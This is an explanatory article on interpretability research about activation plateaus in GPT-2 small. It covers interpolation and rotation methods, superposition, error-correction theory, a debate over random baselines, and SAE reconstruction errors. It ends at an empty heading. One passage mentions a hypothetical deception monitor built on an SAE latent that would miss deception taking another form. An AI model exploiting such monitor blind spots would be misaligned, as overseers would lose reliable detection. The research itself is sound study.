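# Activation plateaus when a language model's residual stream is interpolated toward other real activations

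## How the output's response to a changed activation is measured

An activation plateau is a stretch over which a language model's output barely changes while its internal state moves. To find one, a researcher records the internal states that a model such as GPT-2 produces on two texts, moves the first state step by step toward the second, and runs the rest of the model from each point along the way. For many pairs of texts, the output stays close to the original at first, then changes a lot over a short distance.

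*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, July 2024) described the effect in the smallest GPT-2 model. Two months later, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reported it in two newer model families and named the flat areas "stable regions". *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, June 2026) measured plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

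The effect interests interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally. One proposed explanation is error correction, in which a model's later layers suppress small unwanted activity. If so, the directions in which the output changes soonest may be the ones the model uses in its computation. Whether an experiment supports such a claim depends a good deal on how it changes the activation and what it measures afterwards.

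### The residual stream and activation patching

GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. It has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, meaning that it holds 768 numbers for each token as it computes (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*).

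That list of numbers starts as the sum of a learned vector for the token and a learned vector for its position. Each of the 12 layers then changes it twice, first through an attention block and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which is a small feed-forward network. Each block takes the current vector as input and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The paper describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a block adds available to later blocks unless one of them cancels it. Attention blocks carry information from one token's vector to another's, while MLP blocks work on each token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score per vocabulary entry (the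 logits), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Each token in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model predicts the next token from that position, and most plateau experiments change only the vector there.

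LayerNorm also matters for the choice of method. GPT-2 applies it at the input of every block and again just before the unembedding. It shifts the vector's 768 numbers to a mean of zero, divides them by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Because of the division, doubling the length of a residual-stream vector does not change the next block's input. Length still has some influence, because each block adds its result to the vector as it was before LayerNorm, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

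Researchers use activation patching to change a vector mid-computation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains it with two prompts about capitals. The researcher runs the model on a prompt about France and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and overwrites one component's activation with the stored one. If the model now gives the answer for France, that component carried information that mattered to the answer.

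Plateau experiments use the same trick with a replacement that usually comes from no text at all, because it lies somewhere between two real activations, meaning two vectors the model produced itself while processing text. The vector at the start of the path is the base activation, and the one it moves toward is the target activation. In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel patch at the input to the second layer, so eleven layers still run on the altered vector. (The software counts layers from zero, so papers also call this place "layer 1".)

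The output at the far end of the path depends on how the two prompts are related. If they are equally long and differ only in their last token, inserting the full target vector at the last position leaves every position with the same vector as in an ordinary run on the second prompt, so the output is exactly the second prompt's output. With two unrelated prompts, the last position has the target's vector, but the later attention blocks still draw on the first prompt's earlier tokens, so the output depends on both prompts.

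### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Much interpretability work assumes that a model represents concepts, or features, as directions in the residual stream. On this view an activation x is approximately a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature and each f is that feature's strength on the current input. Only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in GPT-2 small, though far more can be nearly so. Superposition is the hypothesis that models exploit this and store more features than they have dimensions. The price is interference: activity along one feature's direction also registers faintly along many others. Storing features this way can work as long as few of them are active at once. Heimersheim and Mendel suppose on the order of 100 active features in a real activation, out of some 20,000.

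A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network meant to recover those features. Researchers train it on many activations to express each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called an SAE latent. Many latents look meaningful to people. For example, one might become active on legal text and another on French.

An SAE latent can look meaningful without being something the model uses. SAEs are trained to compress a dataset of activations, so they can pick up regularities of the dataset. In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* (2024), Heimersheim imagines a model that never saw Wikipedia in training and an SAE trained on that model's activations over a dataset that includes Wikipedia. He expects the SAE to find a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, though the model had no reason to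 dedicate a direction to it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) provides evidence for this concern. It found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can yield latents with automated interpretability scores surprisingly close to those from a fully trained model. A high score can therefore come from the structure of the text or the architecture.

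A test that does not depend on the dataset is therefore desirable. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) wrote in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that such evidence for SAE features was limited. One candidate is a perturbation test, which pushes a single prompt's activation along the proposed direction and measures how far it must move before the output changes. The proposed direction may have come from data, but the result depends on the model's weights.

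### Two ways to move an activation

The simpler path is a straight line. With A for the base activation and B for the target,

A(α) = A + α(B − A)

and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.3 the vector is 70% base and 30% target. Janiak and colleagues compute the output at 50 evenly spaced values of α. Measuring in fractions makes near and far targets comparable, but it hides how far the vector has travelled. Others therefore fix the length of the step. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, take 100 steps of half a unit each in the direction of the target, 50 units in all, and overshoot if the target is closer than that. They also run a version in hundredths of the distance, because with fixed steps a more distant target tends to produce a later jump for no deeper reason than its distance. Fixed lengths also suit directions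 that have no endpoint, such as the direction of an SAE latent.

A straight path changes the length of the vector as well as its direction (between two equally long vectors, the length dips in the middle). To hold length constant one can rotate instead:

A(θ) = cos(θ) · A + sin(θ) · ‖A‖ · u

Here ‖A‖ is the length, or norm, of A, and the unit vector u points along the part of the chosen direction that is perpendicular to A. Since cos² + sin² = 1, the norm stays at ‖A‖ for every angle θ. The path follows a great circle on a sphere, and the chosen direction only determines which one. Heimersheim and Mendel follow it all the way to 180°, where the vector is −A. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rotate activations, to separate the effect of direction from that of magnitude.

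Angles and distances are easy to convert. Rotating a vector of norm ‖A‖ by θ moves its tip by 2‖A‖ · sin(θ/2) in a straight line. Giglemiani and colleagues give a typical norm of about 56 at the input to GPT-2 small's second layer. A rotation of 40° there comes to

2 × 56 × sin(20°) ≈ 38 units.

When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real activations toward random ones, the output changed very little up to about that angle. They drew the random activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. The typical distance between two real activations at that layer is about 40 according to Giglemiani and colleagues and about 50 according to Heimersheim and Mendel. A move of 38 units is therefore large, between three quarters and nearly all of the typical distance to another text's activation. A 40° rotation in any direction shrinks the component along the original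 vector to 77% of its starting length.

These figures apply to only one layer. At the input to the seventh layer of the same model, Lee and Heimersheim measured a mean distance of 81.59 between real activations, so 38 units would cover less than half that distance.

### Measuring the response

One can compare the model's final predictions or compare vectors from late in the network. For predictions the usual measure is KL divergence,

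KL = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

where p(t) is the original probability of token t, q(t) is its probability after the patch, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Identical predictions give zero, and there is no upper limit. To put a size on it, suppose the original run was certain of one token. With natural logarithms, a KL divergence of 0.5 then means that the patched run gives that token a probability of about 61%. KL divergence responds to what a user of the model would notice, which is its main attraction, though it can bend even a steady change into something like a step.

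The alternative is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors, taken in the residual stream at a late layer. Write F(X) for the late-layer vector at the last token when the researcher patches in X. The response along a straight path is then

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

Janiak and colleagues measure the response after the last layer, as do Giglemiani and colleagues. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure it after the second-to-last layer because the last layer behaves atypically. Some experiments also use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the output vectors with and without the change and ignores their lengths.

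A raw L2 distance of 20 is hard to interpret on its own because residual-stream vectors differ in length between models and layers. Janiak and colleagues therefore divide each distance by the distance at the end of the path. The resulting distance relative to the endpoint, d(α)/d(1), starts at 0 and finishes at 1 for every pair of prompts. It can exceed 1 along the way if the output moves farther from its starting point than the endpoint is.

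A further variant uses both ends. If a and b are the late-layer vectors or logits for the two original texts and x is the corresponding vector from the patched run, the measure is

r = ‖x − a‖ / (‖x − a‖ + ‖x − b‖).

This measure is 0 when the output matches the first text's and 1 when it matches the second's. It always stays between 0 and 1, but it discards information. A value of 0.5 means only that x is equally far from a and b, so an output that resembles neither can also score 0.5.

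### Plateaus, jumps and their length

If everything between the patch and the readout were linear, each equal step in α would move the late-layer vector by the same amount in the same direction. The L2 distance would increase linearly from zero, and both relative measures would equal α, so interpolating 30% of the way would produce 30% of the full change.

A plateau shows up as a curve that stays well below that line. In the clearest cases, the relative distance is nearly flat near α = 0, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens again near the target. The first flat stretch is the plateau, and the steep stretch is the jump, which some papers call a blowup and others a boundary. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the L2 distance in GPT-2 small usually rises along a gentle straight slope before the jump rather than staying flat, and that the slope varies between curves.

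One of the two main ways to measure the plateau's length is to set a threshold and record where the response curve crosses it. Heimersheim and Mendel use a KL divergence of 0.5. Giglemiani and colleagues use an L2 distance of 20 when they compare plateaus around different kinds of base activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the crossing point the plateau-breaking angle. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but abandoned it because sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70 when they measured the response by KL divergence. Some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost at once. They instead set a separate threshold for each pair of directions they compare, at half the smaller of the two peak responses. A further weakness of any threshold is that a curve with a steep but perfectly straight start crosses it early without having a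 jump.

The second method, used by Giglemiani and colleagues, locates the jump at the step where the curve is steepest. It needs no threshold, but the steepest point is inside the jump, so this method overstates the length of the plateau before it. On a bumpy curve, the steepest point can also be in the wrong place. As a check, they also record where the slope first differs from its initial value by more than 10%, which is closer to the plateau's actual end. In their runs toward real activations, this happens at step 24 on average (12 units of distance), while the steepest point comes at step 41 (about 20 units).

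The size of the maximum slope is useful as well as its position. Since d(α)/d(1) rises from 0 to 1 while α does the same, its average slope is always 1. A linear response has a slope of 1 throughout, while a curve that does 90% of its rising between α = 0.3 and α = 0.7 must reach a slope of at least 2.25 somewhere. Janiak and colleagues use the maximum slope to compare how sharp the jumps are in different models. They find the maximum for each curve and then report the median of these maxima. Averaging the curves first would hide the sharpness, because abrupt jumps at different values of α average out to a gentle slope.

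## The first experiment in GPT-2 small, July 2024

Heimersheim and Mendel began the plateau experiments to look for signs of error correction in GPT-2 small, because work on superposition had suggested that models need some form of it. They did the work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and published it as an interim report in which they asked readers to point out mistakes and trivial explanations. Heimersheim ran the experiments and wrote the text, with advice from Mendel.

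### Why superposition might require error correction

The argument starts from the interference that superposition causes. Suppose that a later layer reads the strength of feature k by taking the dot product of the activation x with that feature's direction dₖ, and that every direction has length 1. Apart from the constant vector, the layer gets

x · dₖ = fₖ + Σ fᵢ (dᵢ · dₖ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the strength the layer needs, and the sum is interference.

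Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a dot product that averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√768, or about 0.036. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of their number:

√(100/768) ≈ 0.36.

This is a lot of noise, because an inactive feature should read 0 and an active one 1. With 20,000 features, roughly 1,650 inactive ones would read above 0.5 by chance, while only 100 are actually active. The estimate is rough because training may arrange the directions better than chance would, and real features differ in strength.

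A single layer might still work despite such noise, but errors can build up over many layers. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) analyzed this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* for networks that emulate boolean circuits, where each feature is either on or off and each step combines features with operations such as AND. They proved that one MLP layer can compute the ANDs of many pairs of features with far fewer neurons than pairs, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. But in one of their constructions, the reading error can grow by a factor of about √s per layer, where s is the number of active features. With s = 100, an error of 0.01 could grow tenfold per layer and reach 1 after two layers.

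Their remedy is to put an error-correction layer between the computing layers. It reads each feature, writes the result to a few neurons and then rounds the value at each neuron. Between 0 and 1, the rounding function is

round(x) = 3 · (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Any value below 1/3 becomes 0 and any value above 2/3 becomes 1, with a steep climb in between. A reading of 0.2 therefore vanishes, while 0.8 becomes a clean 1. The graph of this function already has the shape of a plateau followed by a jump.

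With such layers, a network of width d can emulate circuits with about d^1.5 features, to a depth of any polynomial in that number. For d = 768 this is about 21,000, close to the 20,000 features that Heimersheim and Mendel suppose for GPT-2 small. The match means little, because the theorem ignores logarithmic factors and concerns very wide networks, and the construction would break down at GPT-2's size. With 20,000 features, 100 of them active, each neuron would collect readings from about 72 features. If each reading carried noise of 0.36, the neuron's total error would be about 3, nine times what the rounding can remove.

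The theory gives a reason to expect a model that relies on superposition to suppress small activity somewhat, but it gives no estimate of plateau length. It also covers only on/off features. Apollo Research later generalised the framework from compressing logic gates into a network to compressing many small networks into a larger one.

### Two predictions for a perturbed activation

Heimersheim and Mendel drew two predictions from this argument. First, a real activation should have a plateau around it, because a random perturbation spreads a little activity over thousands of features, and each stays below the threshold for correction. Second, the plateau should be shorter toward another real activation, because that perturbation puts its activity into fewer features, which cross the threshold sooner.

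They needed feature directions for the second prediction but did not want to rely on an SAE. Instead they used differences between pairs of real activations, which they called "poor man's feature directions". If each activation contains about 100 features, the difference contains about 200, half of them with a negative sign. A step of length L along this difference changes each of those features by roughly L/√200, or 0.071L. A step of the same length in a random direction changes a typical feature by 0.036L, about half as much.

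These typical values make the prediction look stronger than it is. Among 20,000 features, about 500 would by chance gain at least 0.071L from a random step. A step toward a real activation produces the same chance gains in addition to the intended ones, so its advantage over a random step should be less than a factor of two. Heimersheim and Mendel found a similar complication when they fed random directions into an SAE. Between 10 and 20,000 latents became active, with a peak around 30, though they were unsure whether an SAE's encoder is suited to such inputs. Their explanation also leaves out the negative half of the difference, which weakens features that were already active.

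### The set-up

The inputs were ten-token sequences from OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. Heimersheim and Mendel patched the last position just before the second block and measured the effect at the same position, using KL divergence, L2 distance and cosine similarity. They calculated L2 distance and cosine similarity on vectors from the residual stream after the last block (layer 11 in the software's count) or from the LayerNorm after it.

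They used straight paths and rotations. For the straight paths, they first scaled the direction to the length of the base activation, so every path from a given base was equally long. They matched the random vectors to the covariance of real activations, so these vectors vary most along the same directions as real activations.

The matching matters a great deal. The experiment also tested isotropic vectors, which have no preferred direction, and the output was much less sensitive to them. Real activations vary strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others. Much of an isotropic vector's length lies along the directions with little variation, to which the model is unlikely to respond. Almost any direction derived from real text would seem unusually influential by comparison.

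Jack Lindsey had raised the same problem in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, set single latents to zero or doubled them, and measured how much the model's loss rose. These changes raised the loss more than chance would suggest, but Lindsey wrote that isotropic perturbations were arguably a weak baseline and added stronger ones. His preliminary results supported the view that SAE directions have unusual influence on the output, but he did not compare those directions with differences between real activations.

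### Real and random base activations

To test for plateaus, Heimersheim and Mendel compared base activations from real text with base activations drawn from the matched normal distribution. They moved both toward random activations, so any difference had to come from the base.

With a real base, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, whereas with a random base it rose immediately. Straight paths showed the same difference, as did the late-layer measures, so the flat stretch is unlikely to result only from using KL divergence as the measure.

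They also plotted the output while patching in points from across the plane defined by three real activations. The output changed slowly near each activation and faster in between. They reported that they had normalised the KL divergence incorrectly for this plot, so it serves only as an illustration.

The contrast between real and random bases is the report's strongest finding. The matched random vectors have the same mean and the same spread in every direction as real activations, so GPT-2 must respond to something that these two statistics do not capture. That could be a sparse set of active features, but it could also be any other structure that real text produces and a normal distribution lacks. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledged this, writing that the result really just shows that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution", and that this happens to agree with the theory.

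### Real and random targets

To test the prediction about directions, the experiment used a real base activation and varied the target. The targets were either real activations from unrelated text or matched random activations. The output jumped earlier on the way toward a real target than toward a random one, whether the perturbation was measured as an angle or a distance. Results for other base prompts looked qualitatively similar.

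The angle at which the KL divergence passed their threshold of 0.5 separated the two kinds of target reasonably well, but the separation in the histograms was less clean than they had expected from the curves. Heimersheim suspected either an optical illusion or a poor choice of threshold. He lost confidence in the whole comparison in September 2024, when he and Lee found a flaw in its random baseline.

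### A map of nearby directions

The remaining experiment tested whether the direction toward a real activation is more sensitive than nearby directions. If it is, researchers might be able to find such directions by searching for peaks in sensitivity, without a dataset of activations.

This would have met a challenge that Heimersheim set in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* He wanted a way to tell five real SAE features from five invented ones with similar properties, using the model and at most one prompt. He also had a practical worry. An SAE trained on a model's activations during games of Civilization and Risk might find a latent for strategic deception, although the model computes with a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor built on that latent would then miss deception that takes another form.

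Hänni and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide layers with random weights make the ANDs of their input features linearly readable, even though nothing downstream uses them. A concept can therefore be readable from an activation without the model using it.

Heimersheim and Mendel mapped the neighbourhood by placing three targets at the corners of a triangle and blending them in varying proportions. Each blend defined a new direction from the base activation. They rotated the base activation in each direction until the KL divergence reached 0.5, and coloured the blend's point in the triangle by the angle this took. As a check, they included triangles with three random corners, which they expected to look roughly symmetric. In triangles with one real and two random corners, the real corner appeared to be a local peak of sensitivity.

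A triangle like this covers only two ways of leaving the real direction in a 768-dimensional space. Both lead toward random targets, which had already proved less sensitive in the previous experiment, so a peak at the real corner adds little evidence. The theory implies that the peak should disappear along other routes. If a real target mixes about 100 features, shifting the direction toward any one of them should concentrate the perturbation and make the jump happen earlier. Heimersheim and Mendel expected a subspace of about 100 dimensions in which the real direction is not a peak. They conjectured that the true peaks are single features, and left the search for them to later work.

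### Chan's objection

In a comment on the report, Lawrence Chan argued that these results provide little evidence about superposition. He knew the theory well from his work as fourth author on *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, a project he had joined to help expand an earlier post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, into a paper.

Chan needed only two assumptions. The first is that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text, and that correct behaviour rarely depends on small variations in the input. The second is that the model stores and reads information along the same particular directions. Neither assumption requires the model to have more features than dimensions.

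He argued that plateaus should exist because models behave correctly. If a model answers the same multiple-choice question several times, each time after a different set of five worked examples, its activations will be similar but not identical. To answer correctly each time, its output cannot vary much between them. The output should therefore change little around real activations. A random activation corresponds to no text, so training did not push the model to keep its output stable around it.

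Chan attributed the sensitive directions to linear reading. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given direction the model reads, so a small step along it changes each reading only slightly, whereas a step along the directions the model reads changes those readings a lot. Chan explained the peak in the map of directions in the same way. He regarded the experiments mainly as a sanity check of the measuring techniques and hoped to see the techniques applied to SAE features.

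Evidence from image networks supports him on the contrast between real and random bases. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits. They moved the input image along ellipses, some passing through three training images and others staying far from real data. They measured how strongly the class probabilities responded to small changes in the input, and how often the path crossed from one linear piece of the network's function into another. By both measures, the networks were far more stable near the training images than away from them. Because this contrast appears in networks much simpler than GPT-2, finding it in a language model is weak evidence for any specific theory of that model. Novak and colleagues did not examine whether their networks used superposition, so their result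 does not count against error correction either.

Chan's two assumptions explain less than he suggested, though. Random directions are nearly perpendicular to the reading directions wherever the path begins, so linear reading predicts a weak response from a random base too. But GPT-2's output changed immediately from a random base. That leaves correct behaviour to explain the difference between real and random bases, and correctness constrains the model only for the kinds of variation that occur in text. A 40° rotation is not a small variation, since it covers most of the distance to an unrelated text's activation. A model could be right on every real input and still respond sharply to a random displacement of that size.

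### Heimersheim's reply

Heimersheim agreed that the experiments do not distinguish superposition from its absence. He wrote that he had taken superposition for granted and wanted to learn about error correction. Chan's point about correct behaviour matched his intuition, but he thought it did not explain what mechanism makes the model insensitive. He went through three possible explanations.

One explanation was that the predicted token stays the same because it started out much more probable than any other token. Heimersheim doubted that the KL divergence would stay flat in that case, since it responds to every shift in probability. For example, if the top token's probability falls from 90% to 70%, the prediction is unchanged but the KL divergence is at least 0.116.

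Another possibility was that the late activations do change, but the final LayerNorm, the unembedding or the softmax might turn a sizeable change in the residual stream into a small change in probability. Heimersheim had tried perturbing the 12th layer instead of the 2nd, and the difference between real and random targets disappeared. Those final steps act on both perturbations, so they cannot produce the difference by themselves, and the layers in between must contribute.

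This evidence is useful, but Heimersheim gave it only two sentences and no numbers. He reported that a difference disappeared, which does not establish whether a plateau remained for both kinds of target. It is also slightly unclear which difference he meant, because the report uses the labels "real-other" and "random" for both base activations and targets. He probably meant targets, in which case the flaw in the random baseline also affects this check, and the check does not directly test the more reliable contrast between bases.

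Heimersheim favoured the remaining possibility, that an early perturbation causes less change in later layers when the model starts from a real activation. The L2 distances supported this explanation, and he thought Chan held the same view. The explanation still lacked a mechanism, but he suggested that many could produce the effect, including any in which a ReLU has to pass a threshold. He concluded that some kind of error correction is needed to explain the results, though not necessarily the kind that the theory of superposition describes.

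Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) had already described a simpler mechanism in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. They added noise to the input of one layer at a time in VGG-19, a deep image classifier. The noise had 10% of the length of the layer's normal input, and its relative size fell rapidly as it passed through later layers. They showed that even a purely linear layer can have this effect if it amplifies a few directions much more than the rest and the signal lies along those few. For example, if a layer keeps 10 of 768 dimensions and discards the others, a signal within those 10 passes through whole, while a random perturbation keeps √(10/768), or about 11%, of its length.

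Linear filtering of this sort needs no superposition or thresholds, but it cannot explain what Heimersheim and Mendel saw. It makes the response smaller without changing its shape, so the late-layer distance would still grow in proportion to the perturbation, with no jump. It also would not separate real bases from random ones with the same mean and covariance, because the two sets have the same average squared length after any linear map. GPT-2's plateaus therefore suggest nonlinear processing that depends on structure in real activations beyond their mean and covariance, which supports Heimersheim's claim that something remains to be explained.

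None of the July 2024 experiments tested whether that processing works feature by feature. Hänni and colleagues, including Mendel and Chan, described the plateaus as "weak evidence" for an error-correcting mechanism, and that assessment seems right.

Comparing single features with mixtures would be more informative. Suppose a model reads 100 perpendicular directions. Without thresholds, a step of length L moves the vector of readings a distance L, whether the step follows one direction or spreads evenly over all 100. If each reading has a threshold of 1/3, a step along one direction crosses it after a third of a unit, while an evenly spread step crosses the thresholds only after 3.3 units. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a similar test in 2026, but in the summer of 2024 the more urgent task was to find a fair random direction for comparison.

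## The corrected comparison of directions in GPT-2 small

Heimersheim and Mendel's comparison of real and random targets used flawed directions. They subtracted the base activation from a target activation and moved along the difference, so each step added some of the target and removed some of the base. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison in September 2024 with directions that don't remove any of the base. They then used the new directions to re-examine several findings about SAEs.

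### How much of the base activation a step removes

The straight path from a base activation A to a target activation B is (1 − α)A + αB, so a feature active only in the base text drops to 1 − α of its original strength. If the output changes along this path, it could be because the target's features are getting stronger or because the base's features are getting weaker.

The size of this effect follows from the geometry. Suppose that A and B have the same norm R and that the angle between them is θ. The difference B − A then has length 2R · sin(θ/2), and its component along minus the base is

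(B − A) · (−A) / R = R(1 − cos θ) = 2R · sin²(θ/2).

Dividing this component by the length of B − A leaves sin(θ/2). Each unit of travel toward B therefore includes a movement of sin(θ/2) units straight back along A. With the norm of 56 and the distance of 40 that Giglemiani and colleagues give for the input to the second layer,

sin(θ/2) = 40 / (2 × 56) ≈ 0.36.

An isotropic random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a component of only 0.036 along the base and is as likely to strengthen the base as to weaken it.

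Even 0.36 understates how fast the base's features fade, because all activations share a constant part, which cancels in B − A. Giglemiani and colleagues subtracted an SAE's estimate of that constant from real activations and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.42 between the resulting vectors. If two such vectors are equally long, sin(θ/2) is √((1 − 0.42)/2), or about 0.54.

### Five directions on two million tokens

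Lee and Heimersheim compared five kinds of direction, each scaled to length 1. The random activations in the table have the same mean and covariance as real ones.

| Direction | Construction | Subtracts the base? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | A random direction with no preference for any part of the space | No |
| Random difference | A random activation minus the base activation | Yes |
| Random mixture | One random activation minus another | No |
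| Real difference | A real activation from other text minus the base activation | Yes |
| Real mixture | One real activation from other text minus another | No |

The July experiments had used the two difference directions. The mixtures are new, and they need two activations because a single one would also push the base along the constant part b. In the linear picture of features, subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes b and leaves

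x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ,

which is a combination of feature directions. Roughly half of the features enter with a negative sign. In a difference direction, those negative features are the ones active in the base, so the step switches them off. In a mixture they come from unrelated text and are mostly inactive in the base already. Pushing them below zero may mean nothing to the model, which makes a mixture a somewhat diluted test of feature directions.

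Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the input to GPT-2 small's seventh layer ("layer 6" in the software's count), which they chose because a newer type of SAE that they also wanted to test was available there. They used 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, about 2 million tokens in all, and later confirmed the main comparison on 15 million. The perturbations ranged in length from 0 to 101, and the mean distance between two real activations at that layer was 81.59. For each length, they averaged the KL divergence over all tokens. Lee's online write-up (September 2024) adds the same comparisons for L2 distance after the last layer.

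They perturbed every token position, whereas Heimersheim and Mendel had perturbed only part of the prompt in July. The later attention blocks therefore also used altered vectors from earlier tokens, so perturbations of the same length are not equivalent across the two experiments.

### Differences against mixtures

On average, the difference directions changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures did, for both real and random activations, whether the change was measured by KL divergence or L2 distance. This also held when Lee perturbed the input to the third layer, though the gap in L2 distance there was very small. In a footnote, Lee described perturbations that subtract the base as having "stronger, qualitatively different, effects".

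Random mixtures changed the output much more than isotropic directions did. Because neither direction subtracts the base, this confirms the July observation that isotropic noise is a weak baseline.

Real differences had a stronger effect than random differences, as in July. In the mixtures, where the base stayed in place, adding real activations from text had barely more effect than adding random vectors from a normal distribution.

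This undermines the use of differences between real activations as "poor man's feature directions". If GPT-2 were sensitive to such differences because their length is concentrated in a few hundred features, the real mixture should have kept most of that advantage, because its length is concentrated in about as many. GPT-2's output does change sooner on the way to another text's activation than on the way to a matched random one, so the narrower July observation still holds. The contrast between real and random base activations also holds, because Heimersheim and Mendel used the same kind of direction for both.

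Subtracting the base may explain much of the gap between real and random targets, as Heimersheim later noted, but it cannot explain the gap alone. Real and matched random targets have the same mean and covariance, so steps toward them remove the same amount of the base on average. In the July rotations, the amount removed depended only on the angle, and the jump still came earlier toward real targets. The effect of removing the base must therefore depend on what replaces it. Perhaps a consistent set of features from another text takes over easily once the base's own features have weakened, while a random vector has no such set. In a mixture, either kind of addition has to compete with a base at full strength. The experiment did not test this explanation. Testing it would require a direction that subtracts the base without moving toward any target.

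Mixtures also cannot show whether a single feature would have a larger effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in 2026, and their controls included random differences.

### What an average curve can hide

Lee and Heimersheim's results are averages over millions of tokens, so they don't show whether the curves for individual tokens have plateaus. Suppose each token's KL divergence jumps from 0 to 2 at a single length, and these lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 80 units. The average then rises in a straight line from 0 at 20 units to 2 at 80 units. The average would be the same if every token's KL divergence rose steadily over that range without jumping.

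A flat start in the average KL divergence is also weak evidence of a plateau. When probabilities change only slightly, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Halving a short perturbation therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter, even if everything inside the model responds in proportion, so the curve looks flat near zero. Lee found that the L2 distance after the last layer grew linearly for short perturbations.

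Lee and Heimersheim chose the average because they assumed that more important directions change the output more on average, though they acknowledged that this could be an oversimplification. In the individual curves they examined, mixtures generally had more effect than isotropic directions, but the difference was less clear than in the averages. Their correction therefore concerns how strongly GPT-2 responds to different directions, and is little evidence of how long any particular plateau is.

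### SAE reconstruction errors

The new baseline also changed the interpretation of a March 2024 result, in which Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors are unusually damaging. An SAE reconstructs an activation x as SAE(x), which lies at some distance ε from x. Gurnee replaced x with SAE(x) in GPT-2 small and compared the effect with that of replacing x with a random point also at distance ε. SAE(x) produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer.

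Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations. When Gurnee shortened x by the same amount and kept its direction, the predictions hardly changed, so the difference in length does not explain the gap. The gap also remained when he replaced the activation at a single token. Anthropic's interpretability team took the gap as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors, and Gurnee called the errors "pathological".

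Gurnee's random points were isotropic, which he listed as a possible explanation for the gap. A rough calculation shows how much of the gap this could account for. Suppose that GPT-2 responds equally to k of its 768 dimensions and ignores the rest, and that SAE errors lie entirely within those k. An isotropic error of the same length has only k/768 of its squared length in those dimensions. Because a small KL divergence grows with the square of the change, the SAE error would produce 768/k times as much KL divergence. Values of k between about 170 and 350 would reproduce the whole range that Gurnee found. The real model will not divide its space so neatly, but the calculation shows that the gap could arise without anything unusual about SAE errors.

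Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result and then moved x the same distance along mixture directions. Most of the gap disappeared:

- At every layer, isotropic errors had by far the smallest effect.
- Random mixtures had slightly less effect than real mixtures at every layer.
- The SAE reconstruction had more effect than a random mixture at some layers and less at others.
- At the input to the seventh layer, where they tested several SAEs of different sparsity, the reconstructions and both mixtures had similar effects.

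They could not explain the variation between layers. Lee suggested it might come from the mixture baseline, the SAEs or peculiarities of certain layers.

Lee and Heimersheim concluded that SAE errors are no longer pathologically large against a realistic baseline. That seems right, but matching this baseline is a low standard. An SAE that captured everything the model uses would leave out only what the model ignores, so its errors should do much less damage than a random mixture of the same length. The errors of these SAEs did about as much damage as the random mixture. Similar damage also doesn't mean that the errors are random. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector.

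The comparison with mixtures may also put SAE errors at a disadvantage. Replacing x with SAE(x) deletes the error x − SAE(x), which is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. Mixtures were designed to avoid this kind of subtraction from the base, though here it is small. If deletion is especially harmful, matching mixtures is a slightly better result for SAE errors than it appears.

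### Removing and adding SAE latents

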